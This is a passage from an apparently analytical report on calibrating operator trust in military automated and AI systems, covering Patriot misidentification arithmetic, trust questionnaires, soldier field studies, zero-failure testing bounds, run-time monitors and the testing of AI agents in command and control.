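The same arithmetic can show how much a second source of evidence is worth. Before the label appears, the odds that a track is hostile are 10 to 990, or 1 to 99. A hostile track is 99 times as likely as a friendly one to get a hostile label, so the label multiplies the odds by 99 and makes them even. Suppose that hostile aircraft never answer an IFF signal and that friendly aircraft fail to answer one time in 20. Silence then multiplies the odds by 20, to 20 to 1, which raises the probability to about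 95 percent, above a threshold of 90 percent. But this works only if the crew knows how often friendly aircraft are silent. The battery that fired on the Tornado lacked the unencrypted codes, so any friendly aircraft whose encrypted IFF had failed was certain to be silent. Silence was therefore weaker evidence than usual, and the crew had no figure from which to know this.

### What operators accept and reject

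Testers can check whether operators rely on a machine at the right moments by recording the share of its wrong outputs that operators accept, which rises with overtrust, and the share of its right outputs that they reject, which rises with undertrust. To calculate either share, testers must know which outputs were wrong.

It is easier to count how often the operator agrees with the machine, and many researchers do. Benk and Sokol note that studies have used this count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although the two ideas differ. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observes that many studies of system performance define trust as relying on or complying with the machine. Agreement cannot measure whether trust is calibrated or reliance is appropriate, as three hypothetical operators show. Each sees the same 100 outputs, 90 right and 10 wrong, and accepts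 90 of them.

| Operator | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs accepted | Overall agreement | Rate of accepting wrong outputs | Rate of rejecting right outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who catches every error | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| B, who challenges only right outputs | 80 | 10 | 90% | 100% | 11% |
| C, who accepts nine in ten at random | 81 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 10% |

The two error rates distinguish the three operators, who might all seem perfectly calibrated on agreement alone because each accepts 90 percent of the outputs of a machine that is right 90 percent of the time. The two rates always add up to 100 percent for an operator whose choices have nothing to do with whether the machine is right, such as C, whatever share of outputs they accept. A lower total means that the operator can tell good outputs from bad ones to some extent. B's total of 111 percent means that B's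 interventions do more harm than random ones would.

Testers should also calculate the rates separately for each type of output, because an average doesn't show which error a crew is prone to. A crew that accepts a false hostile label can kill friendly forces, and one that accepts a false friendly label can let a missile through.

Even a perfect crew will not always score zero. In the earlier example, with half of all hostile labels wrong, a crew whose threshold is 20 percent and that has no time to check should fire on every one. This is the best available choice, even though the crew will accept every false hostile label. The fair comparison is therefore with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and faces the same consequences, an approach that Guo and colleagues developed in 2024 and that Benk and Sokol discuss. Without that comparison, an evaluator may blame a crew for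 the outcome, as the Army board blamed the tactical director.

A reliable machine rarely makes errors, so testers may see too few to estimate how often a crew would accept one. They can plant errors in a simulator, but a crew that sees many planted errors may become more suspicious than it would be in service.

### Asking operators whether they trust the system

Relying on a machine does not prove that a person trusts it. Porter and Fealing note in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Institute for Defense Analyses, July 2022) that people may rely on a machine because they are bored or because a task is too strenuous to do alone. The usual way to find out whether trust is involved is to ask them.

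Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a guide for military testers, count more than 60 questionnaires on trust in automation, robots and computers, and warn that their quality varies widely. Some yield a single score, which can show whether a person trusts a system, while others divide trust into parts and can suggest why. Short questionnaires suit repeated use during a task and long ones fit better between missions, but people who face too many questions answer carelessly. Razin and Alexander recommend combining surveys with behavioral and physiological measures, since surveys capture only what people are aware of. They also advise against designing systems to maximize trust, though vendors have a commercial interest in doing so.

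ARL (2024), a report from the Army Research Laboratory, analyzed a widely used questionnaire by Jian and colleagues and found that researchers learn more if they score trust and distrust separately. A soldier might admire a weapon's aim but be wary of standing near it, and a single total would let the two responses offset each other. Changing a questionnaire to suit a new system is also risky, because altering parts of a validated survey can easily invalidate it, according to *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines how researchers have used the Trust in Automated Systems Scale.

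The Institute for Defense Analyses developed its own questionnaire, the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). People rate nine statements, and scores run from 1 to 7. Four statements concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Wojton, Porter and colleagues validated it in 2020 with a military-affiliated sample and a civilian one. In both, the answers grouped into understanding and performance as intended, and the scores predicted those on related measures. In an April 2022 presentation, Porter and Fealing made much broader claims, recommending TOAST for any person using any system and for predicting when operators will misuse or neglect one.

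The experiment Porter and Fealing reported three months later gave that recommendation little support. They recruited 294 people online to sort pictures of live cartridges and empty casings with an automated assistant called Helper. Helper was right 90 percent of the time for about half the participants and 60 percent of the time for the rest. Within each group, half read an explanation of how Helper worked, and half read a text of similar length that did not explain it. In the first phase, participants could override Helper on any item, but each override caused a one-second delay. In the second, they had to choose in advance whether they or Helper would sort the next four items, with a penalty per error that ranged from 1 to 100 points. Participants completed TOAST before training and after each phase.

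After the first phase, TOAST scores had fallen among people with the poor Helper and stayed level among those with the good one, as they should if TOAST is a valid measure of trust. After the second phase, scores fell by about the same amount in both groups, even though neither Helper had become less accurate. The penalties or the loss of freedom to intervene case by case may have lowered them. In either case, the scores reflected something besides the Helper's reliability.

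Higher penalties led more people to sort by hand, with the share rising from 56 percent at the lowest penalty to the high 60s at the largest ones. The threshold implies a rise, because the effort of sorting by hand stays the same while the penalty for Helper's errors grows, but this rise is small for a hundredfold increase in the penalty. A person's final TOAST score did not predict how steeply their choices changed with the penalty (the correlation was −0.03, indistinguishable from zero).

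This result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it looks. Someone who trusts Helper completely and uses it at every penalty has a slope of zero, and so does someone who distrusts it completely and never uses it, so the slope is a poor test of a trust questionnaire. Porter and Fealing also suspect that the random order of the penalties affected people's choices, and the participants were strangers earning a dollar or two for a sorting game. The experiment does not show whether TOAST scores predict reliance in a trained crew.

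Even a questionnaire that predicted behavior well could not establish calibration by itself. A TOAST score of 5.5 cannot be compared directly with a reliability of 90 percent because the two are on different scales. The understanding statements also measure how well people think they understand a system. Patriot crews who had mastered their drills and believed they were ready would probably have scored high on these statements. Testers could learn more by asking a crew how many of the system's next 20 hostile labels they expect to be false, then comparing the answer with the actual number.

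Some researchers are moving in this direction by tying questions to particular tasks. Lee's *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (2025) proposes a measure called responsivity, which presents people with a specific situation, such as an unverified email that appears to come from the company's IT team. In pilot data, scores were higher and varied less when the system had been set up to be more responsive. But some participants appear to have copied and pasted their answers, and Lee has not yet related the scores to behavior.

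### The soldier studies at Picatinny Arsenal

The Pentagon has acknowledged that there is no good measure. In 2023 its research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University founded the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). They did so because no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems, according to the university's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*. The center gave responsibility for weapons to the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey.

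*Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory's work. The researchers thought that existing questionnaires were too general for weapons in battle, and that most had been validated on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. They therefore collected data from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six increasingly realistic events.

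| Event | Soldiers | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Planned two attacks with no robots, then with the armed drones and four-legged robots expected by 2030 and 2040 |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four systems drop munitions, handled them, and heard explanations of their failures |
| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and armed four-legged robot while researchers measured performance and reliance |
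| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Trained with new systems and used them over three weeks, by day and by night, with simulated munitions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning software in platoon exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Dropped training rounds from a drone (18 soldiers) or fired an armed four-legged robot (6 soldiers) |

The researchers built the virtual environment from the terrain and scenarios of the tabletop exercise, and included mistakes that operators and machines had made in the earlier events. At the force-on-force exercise, they lived alongside the soldiers for a month and attached audio recorders to uniforms and cameras to the operators. Eleven members of one platoon answered trust questionnaires before and after training on an armed drone, again after the platoon missions, and again after the company missions. This setting is much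 better than an online game because the soldiers had real equipment and reasons to care whether it worked.

The laboratory also wrote a new questionnaire with advice from soldiers at West Point. It asks respondents to compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as staying concealed, providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. The researchers analyzed answers from 67 participants across three events and extracted four underlying factors. The first was whether the machine followed the mission plan and worked, the second whether it was negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, since answers that expressed trust lowered the score on it. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, and blamed some confusing questions, including ones that asked two things at once. Mezzacappa's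 March 2025 presentation, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*, lists only the first two factors.

The live-fire event came closest to a direct test of calibration. The researchers divided the drone users into three groups whose drones succeeded at different rates, which could have shown whether trust followed reliability, but the event ended when all three drones broke. The four-legged robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six users managed to align its sights and complete a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues call the breakdown an important data point on trust, but they have not published the scores or analyzed most of the recordings. So far the program has shown that researchers can collect detailed data on trust during realistic exercises, but not whether those soldiers trusted their weapons too much or too little.

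*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a companion survey from the laboratory, reports on four questionnaires given to groups of between 10 and 140 people, mostly American soldiers. Respondents were more comfortable with AI that finds and identifies targets than with AI that attacks them, and their views on AI that attacks ranged from total refusal to full acceptance. They judged weapons as a whole, and worried as much about batteries, weather and weight as about software. One piece of guidance to the designers was "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". They also wanted the information that calibration requires: success and failure rates from similar missions, and results from tests by disinterested outsiders.

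Two of the smaller questionnaires, with 22 and 10 respondents, asked how confident an AI would have to be before the soldier acted on its output. The average answer was between 70 and 80 percent, and nobody went much below 60. By the threshold rule, a soldier who requires 75 percent before firing treats a wrongful attack as three times as bad as a missed target. In written answers to a different questionnaire, some respondents demanded 100 percent accuracy in identifying friendly forces and civilians. No classifier can meet that standard, and the rule would require it only if a wrongful attack were infinitely worse than a missed target. The samples are too small to show what soldiers in general would accept. A stated confidence is also useful only if it is accurate, meaning that about three-quarters of the tracks scored at 75 percent are hostile at the base rate the crew faces.

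### CRiDiT, a system that measures the gap as people work

Questionnaires before and after a mission can miss what happens during it. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) describes software designed to calculate the gap between a person's trust and a machine's trustworthiness at every step of their work, and to intervene when the gap grows too wide. Fifteen people used the software, which was built around a chatbot, for hiring, financial or legal tasks, producing 144 recorded steps.

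CRiDiT keeps two running estimates between 0 and 1. The machine estimate, M, is calculated using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for combining conflicting evidence. The method divides the weight of each piece of evidence among "trustworthy", "untrustworthy" and "undecided", and M is the combined weight on "trustworthy" plus half the weight on "undecided". The human estimate, H, uses a related method, subjective logic, to combine a person's ratings with their decisions to accept or reject each answer. If H and M differ by more than a set margin, the software declares overtrust (H above M) or undertrust (H below M), displays a warning, and can prompt the chatbot to correct or explain itself. Unknown to the participants, researchers injected faults, chose when to send prompts, and entered the evidence from which the software calculated M.

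In one legal session, the participant's H had risen to 0.876 when an injected fault cut M to 0.492, and the software recorded the gap of 0.384 as overtrust. One step later, after the participant had seen the faulty answer, H fell to 0.650 and the gap shrank to 0.158. Part of the recorded overtrust was due to timing, because the software had updated M before the participant could see the fault.

Across all sessions, H did not change after 16 of the 25 faults. It also stayed the same after 21 of the 26 overtrust warnings that the software displayed without an accompanying prompt. This suggests that a general reminder to verify the output is a poor remedy for overtrust, although the study had no control group and the researchers chose when to intervene.

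Ding and colleagues acknowledge three failures in the design. The software started M at 0.925, the chatbot model's score on a general knowledge test, while participants' initial H averaged 0.658, so all 15 began in "undertrust" before asking a question. The designers had also set the narrowest margin for legal work, where they judged the risk highest, so that CRiDiT would intervene most readily there. It intervened least there, on 64 percent of steps, against 82 percent in finance, because gaps in the legal sessions happened to be smaller. Finally, the software responded to overtrust with explanations, which narrowed the gap in only one of four cases. Corrections narrowed it in all six cases, but by raising M, since the researchers recorded each correction as evidence in the machine's favor. The participant's trust rose in half of those cases. A missile crew could not close the gap by improving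 the machine, because it cannot improve its radar during an engagement.

A more basic problem with H is that acceptance and rejection make up about 85 percent of its weight, so it mostly measures agreement, and the comparison of operators A, B and C applies to it in full. M records values the researchers typed in. Ding and colleagues' most useful proposal for the next version is to keep the evidence behind each number instead of comparing two totals, because a gap alone cannot show whether the person or the machine needs attention. They also want to base the machine's starting score on its performance on the task at hand. A battery would likewise need an estimate that starts from test results on the relevant kind of track and changes as measured errors accumulate.

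### The argument that trust is the wrong target

Benk and Sokol's objection to calibrated trust as a general aim, published in October 2026, has five steps.

1. Deciding how far to trust a machine is only one of several ways to handle uncertainty. People also follow rules and routines, or proceed in small steps that they can reverse.
2. Calibrated trust presupposes that someone can tell which outputs are correct, that the standard of correctness stays the same while the person uses the machine, and that the goals and options are already settled.
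3. Many decisions for which people now use AI lack these features. Benk and Sokol call them large-world problems.
4. In a large-world problem, the hard part is working out what the goals and options are. Perfectly calibrated trust does not help with this, and concentrating on it can hide a mistake at that level.
5. Designers should therefore help people and machines to frame decisions and choose strategies together, and should not judge success mainly by whether people accept the right recommendations.

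In one illustration, a hiker is at a fork in the trail with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly identifies the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips and is injured. The hiker's trust in the tool was well placed, but path length was the wrong thing to ask about.

The first two steps are sound. Armed forces rely heavily on rules adopted in advance, such as the order to keep Patriot launchers in standby. The second step follows directly from the threshold formula, which requires a checkable probability and agreed costs.

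A British trial supports the third. In October 2025, scientists from the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used methods from a US research program to run simulated mass-casualty scenarios in which medical triage had no correct answer. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants faced questions such as whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first. They then reviewed the decisions of a "medic", in fact an AI, whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own, and chose whether to delegate to it. Nobody can sort such decisions into right and wrong, so the rates of accepting wrong outputs and rejecting right ones have no meaning here. A participant's willingness to delegate might reflect only shared values.

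Doubts about treating trust as a single target also come from inside the defense establishment. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), an Institute for Defense Analyses report quoted in the Naval Postgraduate School's *T&E of AI and Autonomy*, calls it unhelpful to speak of trust in AI as one thing. Tate adds that design choices and testing cannot build in any important kind of trust without further deliberate work.

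The usual reply to Benk and Sokol is that calibration needs a better definition, which decision theory can supply. Guo and colleagues provide one by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker. Hullman and colleagues add that an experiment without a fully specified decision problem can describe what people do but cannot show that they did it badly. Benk and Sokol answer that this approach works only once the decision problem is settled, which excludes the cases that interest them. They are right, but the reply still holds for problems that are settled.

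A stronger reply is that the first four steps do not establish the fifth. Someone who asks an AI to help frame a problem is still relying on it, and still has to judge how well it frames problems. Benk and Sokol also concede that it is difficult to judge a decision by the process behind it, because people tend to look at the outcome, and they offer no measure that a tester could use in place of the two error rates. They do not reject calibration where a machine proposes one output and a person accepts or rejects it, which is roughly the situation of a Patriot operator shown a hostile label.

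Their objection is strongest against the other half of the threshold, which is how bad killing a friend is compared with missing a missile. Investigators can find out how often a hostile label is right, and a crew can learn the figure, but weighing the two harms is a matter of judgment. The soldiers in the Picatinny survey disagreed about how certain they would need to be. If commanders leave that judgment to the crew, two crews with the same perfectly calibrated trust in a radar may make opposite decisions about the same track.

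## Testing: what reliability operators should expect

The rule for when to fire depends on a probability, and for a new system that probability has to come from tests. A reliable machine fails rarely, so its tests often end with no failures. Passing 300 trials out of 300 shows only that failures are probably rare, though a crew told of the result may conclude that the system doesn't fail.

### The zero-failure bound

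Let p be the chance that the system fails in any one trial, and suppose it passes n independent trials without a failure. The chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This gives

p ≈ 3/n.

When a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, at least 95 in 100 such tests would have produced a failure. A clean run of 300 trials supports a failure rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 support a rate below about 0.1 percent. If one trial fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials support only a rate below about 1.6 percent.

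The bound is an upper limit, and the true failure rate may be far lower. A system that passes 300 trials might fail only once in a million, but the trials give a crew no reason to believe so. Where a mistake could kill friendly forces, commanders should plan as if the failure rate were at the upper limit.

Even a low upper limit on the error rate can allow many errors in a large war. Suppose that before 2003 testers had flown 300 friendly aircraft past a Patriot radar and the computer had labeled none of them a missile. That result would have been consistent with an error rate just under 1 percent, or about 400 aircraft mislabeled as missiles across the coalition's 41,000 sorties. The testers would have needed about 123,000 passes without an error to show that fewer than one such mistake was likely in the whole war.

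The armed forces typically field explosives only after analysis puts the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in 10 million, according to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Proving this directly would take at least 3 million trials without such a failure, so engineers instead build an argument from all the evidence they have. Sparrow and colleagues expect autonomous systems to need the same treatment.

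The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) note in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* that a trained neural network controller typically gives the same output for the same input. If testers run ten scenarios 30 times each and nothing varies between runs, the 300 results count as only ten trials, and the ceiling is about 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

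### How conditions multiply

The bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose ten factors affect a classifier, including weather, altitude, speed and jamming, and each has five settings. There are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one trial a minute, day and night, testers would need more than 18 years to try each combination once. To show a failure rate below 1 percent in every combination, they would need about 2.9 billion trials.

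Testers need far fewer trials if failures depend on only one or two factors at a time. The ten factors yield 1,125 possible pairs of settings, and a few dozen well-chosen trials can include every pair. But some failures need more than two conditions. The Tornado shootdown involved a descending flight path, a failed encrypted IFF and a battery without the unencrypted codes. Trials chosen to cover every pair could have included each pair of these conditions without ever combining all three.

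Sparrow and colleagues think that statistical sampling will fail for the more complex autonomous systems. Testers can draw a representative sample only if they know how often each situation will arise in service, and for these systems they usually don't. A system that performs well in two similar situations may also perform badly in a situation between them. Enemies add to the problem by seeking out the conditions in which the systems fail.

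The problem does not affect every autonomous system. Anti-lock brakes compare a well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, and traditional tests work well for them. Sparrow and colleagues expect these tests to also work well for military systems that add only a little autonomy to existing equipment.

A failure rate also doesn't show whether machines fail separately or together. Vehicles with the same design and training are likely to share weaknesses. A rate of 1 percent might mean that one vehicle in 100 fails on a typical day, or that every vehicle fails on one day in 100. A commander can cover for one missing vehicle, but could lose a battle if every vehicle fails at once.

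### Simulation, edge tests, monitors and staged release

When testers can't run enough real trials, they usually turn to simulation. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) recommends running thousands of simulated cases and then testing the real system on corner cases, which are extreme combinations that span its range. If the real system behaves in those cases as it did in simulation, testers have some reason to believe the other simulated results.

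Live trials largely determine how much simulated trials are worth. Suppose a system passes 30,000 simulated trials, which puts its simulated failure rate below 0.01 percent, and 60 live trials all match the simulation. The matches show only that the simulation is wrong in fewer than 5 percent of cases. Every real failure is either one the simulation predicts or one it misses, so the upper bound on the real failure rate is still about 5 percent. Another million simulated trials would barely lower it. Corner cases may expose a bad simulation sooner than random ones would, but no formula gives how much sooner. The simulation must also match the current design, and the Board found that some programs had stopped updating their models as the system changed.

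Hobbs and colleagues, most of whom work at the Aerospace Corporation, propose testing spacecraft control software in stages, from simulation to orbit. The software runs in a simple simulation, then a detailed one, and then on the flight processor. It is next connected to real sensors and motors, then tried on laboratory robots that imitate a spacecraft's motion, and finally tested in orbit. At every stage, the software's actions affect what it senses next. Older spacecraft tests often use recorded data, which can show that the software runs but not where its decisions would lead. The laboratory robots add realistic disturbances because, at a scale of one meter to a kilometer, a one-centimeter error represents ten meters in space. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet injected faults such as a broken sensor into their hardware tests, so those tests show little about how the software handles damage.

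Testers can also search for failures directly. Sparrow and colleagues point to tools that concentrate trials where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Such a search finds more failures per trial than random sampling, so it can't be used to estimate the failure rate. If 200 of 1,000 deliberately difficult cases fail, crews should not expect one failure in five in service. Testers who reported that figure without explaining how the cases were chosen would cause undertrust. Testers need random trials to estimate the failure rate and searches to find weak spots, and they should report the two sets of results separately.

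No test will cover everything, so designers add run-time monitors, which check the system while it works. In one arrangement the Defense Science Board described in 2016, a robot runs each command through an onboard simulator before acting and rejects any command that would break its rules. The Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) recommends that AI systems, as far as possible, alert operators to information unlike anything in the systems' training. Hobbs and colleagues combine a "watchdog", which checks for signs of declining performance inside the neural network, with guardrails that enforce hard safety limits.

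A monitor that alerts operators when conditions change can help them lower their trust at the right moment. But if unfamiliar situations are rare, even an accurate monitor will give mostly false alerts, like the ship's alarm described earlier. Testers therefore need to measure the monitor's reliability as well as the system's.

Staged release puts a system into service in a narrow set of conditions and widens them as evidence accumulates. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap", in which nobody trusts a system enough to give it the testing that would justify trust. One way to close the gap is to start with a less dangerous task. Early experiments with AI on spacecraft have mostly controlled which way the craft points, because pointing errors are easier to survive than errors in where it travels. In 2016 the Defense Science Board suggested that the Pentagon use logistics planning to try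 out methods for testing software that learns, since experts can readily judge each plan and users can return to an earlier version.

Each new set of conditions needs its own evidence. A ship's classifier might pass 3,000 trials on the open sea, but that would not lower the upper limit on its failure rate near a coast. Experience in service counts as evidence only if someone checks whether the outputs were right, because a lack of complaints may mean that nobody noticed the errors.

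According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the Pentagon released it. The services sent prototypes because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan had created urgent demand. Troops found valuable new uses for them, but their training and concepts of operation were often immature.

### Why people and machines need a joint test

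Suppose a machine misses 5 percent of threats and an operator working alone misses 10 percent. If their misses are unrelated and the operator keeps searching as carefully as before, together they miss 0.5 percent. If the operator stops searching because the machine is doing it, they miss 5 percent. Separate tests of the machine and the operator give the same results in both cases, although one team misses ten times as many threats as the other.

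The same uncertainty applies to a well-known comparison between human analysts and Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding objects in imagery. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the analysts. Analysts who always accepted Maven's answer would have dropped to 60 percent. If the two made unrelated errors and the analysts always knew which answer to prefer, they could have reached nearly 94 percent. The published figures don't show where in that range analysts using Maven would have fallen. They also describe the software of 2024, so they shouldn't determine how much anyone trusts Maven today.

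Car accidents show how a machine can work as designed while the team fails. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two Teslas that hit stationary fire trucks at high speed while in driver-assistance mode. The cars' radar produced many false alarms for stationary objects, so the designers made the software ignore such objects and relied on drivers to watch for real obstacles. The drivers were distracted. Investigations were still open in 2018, but Sparrow and colleagues thought the cars had probably behaved as intended. The software could have passed a test against its specification, because the mistake was expecting people to stay alert for long periods with nothing to do.

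A joint test must also record the machine's detections and decisions, and what the operator saw and did, so that testers can explain a failure. If an operator misses a threat, the radar may not have detected it, or the software may have misclassified it, withheld an alert as unnecessary, or displayed the alert badly. The operator may also have overlooked a good alert. Better training would help mainly in that last case.

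Giving operators more information can make them perform worse. Sparrow and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Chen and Barnes, in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with advice from a software agent called RoboLeader. In one version, the agent only recommended a new route. In another it also gave a reason, such as dense fog, and in a third it added how old the information was. People did best with the reason alone. Those who also saw the age of the information became overloaded and complacent. A designer could easily have assumed that the most detailed version would calibrate trust best.

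The Defense Science Board proposed in 2012 that operators start working with a system before it is finished, with a person playing the part of the machine. This works well for developing procedures and learning what operators want from the system, but it calibrates trust poorly because the person makes different mistakes from the machine.

Joint tests are expensive, and the number of crews limits what testers can learn from them. If 12 crews complete 25 trials each, testers have 300 trials of the machine but have seen only 12 crews. The results may be a poor guide to how a less experienced crew would perform, so the crews in the test should resemble the ones who will use the system, including in how much training they have had.

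### A map of where the system fails

Trainers and doctrine writers need test results that show where the system fails, with the evidence for each set of conditions, not just a pass or an overall score. The table shows some of these results for a classifier on an imaginary ship. The ceilings are 95 percent bounds.

| Conditions | Trials | Wrong labels | Ceiling on failure rate | Use in training | Use in doctrine |
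|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea, clear weather | 600 | 0 | 0.5% | Practice accepting correct labels quickly | Allow automatic identification |
| Open sea, heavy rain | 60 | 0 | 5% | Explain how little evidence there is | Require a second sensor |
| Near a coast, clear weather | 200 | 20 | 14% | Practice on the 20 errors, mixed with correct labels | Require a person to confirm each label |
| Near a coast, with jamming | 0 | None recorded | Unknown | Teach crews to recognize jamming | Forbid automatic identification until tested |

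A report that listed only failures would make the two open-sea rows with no errors look identical, although the evidence for clear weather is ten times as strong. The map should also separate the two kinds of wrong label and record how often the test crews caught each. It should include untested conditions too, because crews may otherwise assume that no reported failures means no failures.

Crews also need to know whether a weakness is permanent. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a radar that detects moving objects by the shift in frequency of their echoes. It should easily detect fast vehicles, so failures to do so suggest a fault that engineers can fix. With slow vehicles, wind causes false alarms, and engineers can reduce these alarms only by making the radar miss more real targets. Some stationary vehicles look exactly like their background, and no adjustment will let the radar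 detect them. Crews might need a temporary workaround for the fault and permanent training on the stationary vehicles. For slow vehicles, commanders have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a target.

The XM204, an Army munition that soldiers place on the ground to attack passing vehicles, is a real example. After operational testing, the Pentagon's test office told the Army to correct its training materials so that soldiers would understand the sensor's limits and avoid terrain that impairs it. Such training tells soldiers where not to rely on the weapon. The Defense Science Board found training problems among the test office's 2022 findings on seven systems, including the XM204. In 2024 it recommended that the services plan from the start to use operational tests to improve training. Patriot had no such process for getting the findings on its misclassified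 tracks to its crews.

In 2016 the Board also suggested giving operators a history of a learning machine's training and experience, much as a soldier's service record helps colleagues judge what to expect. Such a record could help calibrate trust if it included failures, because otherwise it would mostly show how long the machine had been in use.

### Building trust and calibrating it

The Pentagon's advisers have often called for "building trust", which is a different goal from calibrating it. If a system tested badly, a program to calibrate trust would lower operators' expectations, while a program to build trust would still try to raise them.

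By this standard, the Defense Science Board's 2012 advice was mixed. It called for training that would "explicitly build trust in autonomous systems" and confirm the expected savings in personnel. The Board saw trust as the key to removing people who performed or backed up functions such as takeoff and navigation. Those savings are a legitimate aim, but they give managers a reason to want trust whether or not the system deserves it. The Board also asked testers to measure trust that a system would interact with its supervisor as intended, which could help match trust to reliability.

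The 2016 study came closer to calibration. It warned that both overtrust and undertrust lead to misuse, and called for operators to be able to tell when a machine was outside the conditions it was designed for. Yet it also asked senior officials to oversee "an integrated approach to building trust" and proposed a campaign to win public confidence. It focused on speeding up adoption, which undertrust hinders.

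Sparrow and colleagues wrote in 2018 that operators must do more than learn to trust a machine, because "the trust must be calibrated to the actual characteristics of the automated system". They recommended training on the logic of the system, the principles behind its interface and the conditions in which it will operate. But they also favored machines that behave somewhat like people, partly because such features encourage trust. This suggestion conflicts with their main advice, because a friendly voice would raise trust in a bad classifier as readily as in a good one.

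The Board's 2024 report moved back toward building trust. It adapted a model by the philosopher Andrea Ferrario and colleagues that classifies trust by whether operators believe a system is trustworthy and whether they will rely on it without control. Operators who do both have "paradigmatic trust", and the Board considers creating it one of the purposes of testing. Operators who believe the system is trustworthy but still want control have "deviant" trust. The Board attributes this to instinctive suspicion or unconscious bias and says training typically handles it.

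That diagnosis is often wrong. An operator may correctly believe that a classifier is right 95 percent of the time and still want to check its hostile labels, because a check takes ten seconds and an error could kill a friendly crew. Checking is sensible under the threshold rule, and training that removed the operator's caution would make the results worse. The same report gives better advice elsewhere, where it recommends alerts about unfamiliar data and tests that inform training.

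Trying to raise trust is sometimes justified. Crews who reject a system that has passed demanding tests need to see the evidence, and their trust should rise as a result. But setting higher trust as the target before the results are in would give testers an incentive to show crews the successes and leave out the rest of the results.

### Agents in command and control

These methods are harder to apply to newer systems. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools, and may keep a memory or hand tasks to other agents. The department promised rigorous testing.

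*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identifies eight assumptions that the practices depend on. It concludes that AI agents weaken all eight. An agent's test results may still be accurate, but they give less reason to expect the same behavior in service.

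The zero-failure bound assumes that repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process. An agent's early choices affect its later ones, so small differences can grow over a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps with a 1 percent chance of error at each, and any error makes the task fail. If the errors are unrelated, the task fails about 18 percent of the time. An agent's errors are often related, so testers have to run the whole task many times to find the real failure rate.

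Agents also make it harder to decide which cases are alike. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, a system proposes moving a maintenance unit and also proposes moving the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who groups both as "unit reassignments" might test only the harmless one. In another scenario, an agent keeps a picture of activity at sea from one watch to the next and mixes its own past guesses with real observations. Its software version never changes, so nothing prompts a new test, but its behavior may no longer match the old test results.

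Richard and colleagues think that testers could still support narrower claims if the necessary methods mature. Testers might show that an agent is reliable in one defined role, or that software checks the agent's most consequential actions against fixed rules before the agent takes them. They could also measure how much the agent's plans vary when it repeats the same task. Someone would need to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty, and the evidence would need a date or event after which it no longer counts. Car makers similarly define the roads, speeds and weather in which an automated car may drive. The conditions of war are harder to define in advance because an enemy has good reason to create conditions outside the definition.

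Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems from the properties of agents and ran no experiments on command-and-control systems. They also relied on public documents, so classified programs may already have solutions. Still, the military wants to buy systems that perform long tasks, have changing memory and choose their own sources, and each of these features makes a fixed reliability figure harder to defend.

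The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, has called for a shared evaluation harness, which is software that runs systems through a set of tests and scores the results. It could let the military compare companies' products on the same tasks, with the same definition of failure. The harness would help operators most if it reported results separately for each condition and tested systems with people using them. A single ranking could mislead operators, especially if companies tuned their products to a fixed set of tests.

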